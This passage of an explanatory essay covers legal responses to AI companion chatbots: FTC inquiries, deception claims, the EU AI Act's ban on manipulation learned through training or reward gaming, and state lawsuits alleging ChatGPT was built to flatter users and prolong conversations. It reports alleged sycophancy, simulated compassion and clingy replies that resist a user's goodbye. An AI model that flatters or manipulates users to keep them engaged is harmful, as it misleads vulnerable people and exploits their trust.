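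In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm. It used a power that allows it to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. The answers could show which signals each company trains on, which outsiders can only guess at.

A claim of deception might suit the daughter best. If a company advertises a chatbot that "talks just like your mother" and then lets training change how it talks, the advertisement becomes misleading, even if it was accurate on the day the daughter signed up. To prove this, she would need her mother's letters and a few hundred of the chatbot's replies, but she wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company intended to deceive her. Some state laws do require intent for certain claims, especially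 those about facts that a company left out.

European law addresses learned manipulation more directly. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble explains that the company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulation from their training data or by gaming human feedback. The threshold of significant harm would still exclude most clingy replies to a user saying goodnight. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, which could cover milder cases but is not yet law.

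### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and subscriptions. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona alleges the company designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

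According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint treats GPT-4o's flattery as a designed feature. OpenAI attributes it to the combined effect of several changes. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That doesn't prove much by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

Some of the states' claims against OpenAI could succeed even if ChatGPT's flattery was an accident. Iowa accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings or restrict use by minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and other states allege that it misled people about safety. These claims would be weaker if OpenAI could show that it had tested for the problem and described the remaining risk honestly.

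OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states answer that the current version isn't clearly safer.

### Free speech and adult choice

American companies can also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment. Article 48 is vulnerable to this objection because it bans kinds of speech, including anything framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". Even laws meant to protect children can fail on these grounds. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Judge Conway left the First Amendment question open, and she allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech.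 The federal government may side with the companies. According to Nelson Mullins, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds.

A rule about how companions are trained might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a list of forbidden sentences. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as protected expression, but expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are protected too. A reward model that predicts whether someone will write back seems closer to those feeds, because it isn't built on a view of what a simulated mother should say. But a company could reply that it also writes the characters and their instructions, and no court appears to have settled which kind of feed a chatbot more closely resembles.

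The other objection is that adults should be free to choose a comforting fiction. This is a strong objection to the Chinese draft's ban on simulated relatives, which would have applied to a lucid widow of 75 as well as to someone who was confused. It is a weaker objection to a rule that the simulation must accept a goodbye, since a user who wants to keep talking can choose not to say it. The daughter might want her simulated mother to plead with her, and a company could offer that as a setting that stays off until she asks for it.
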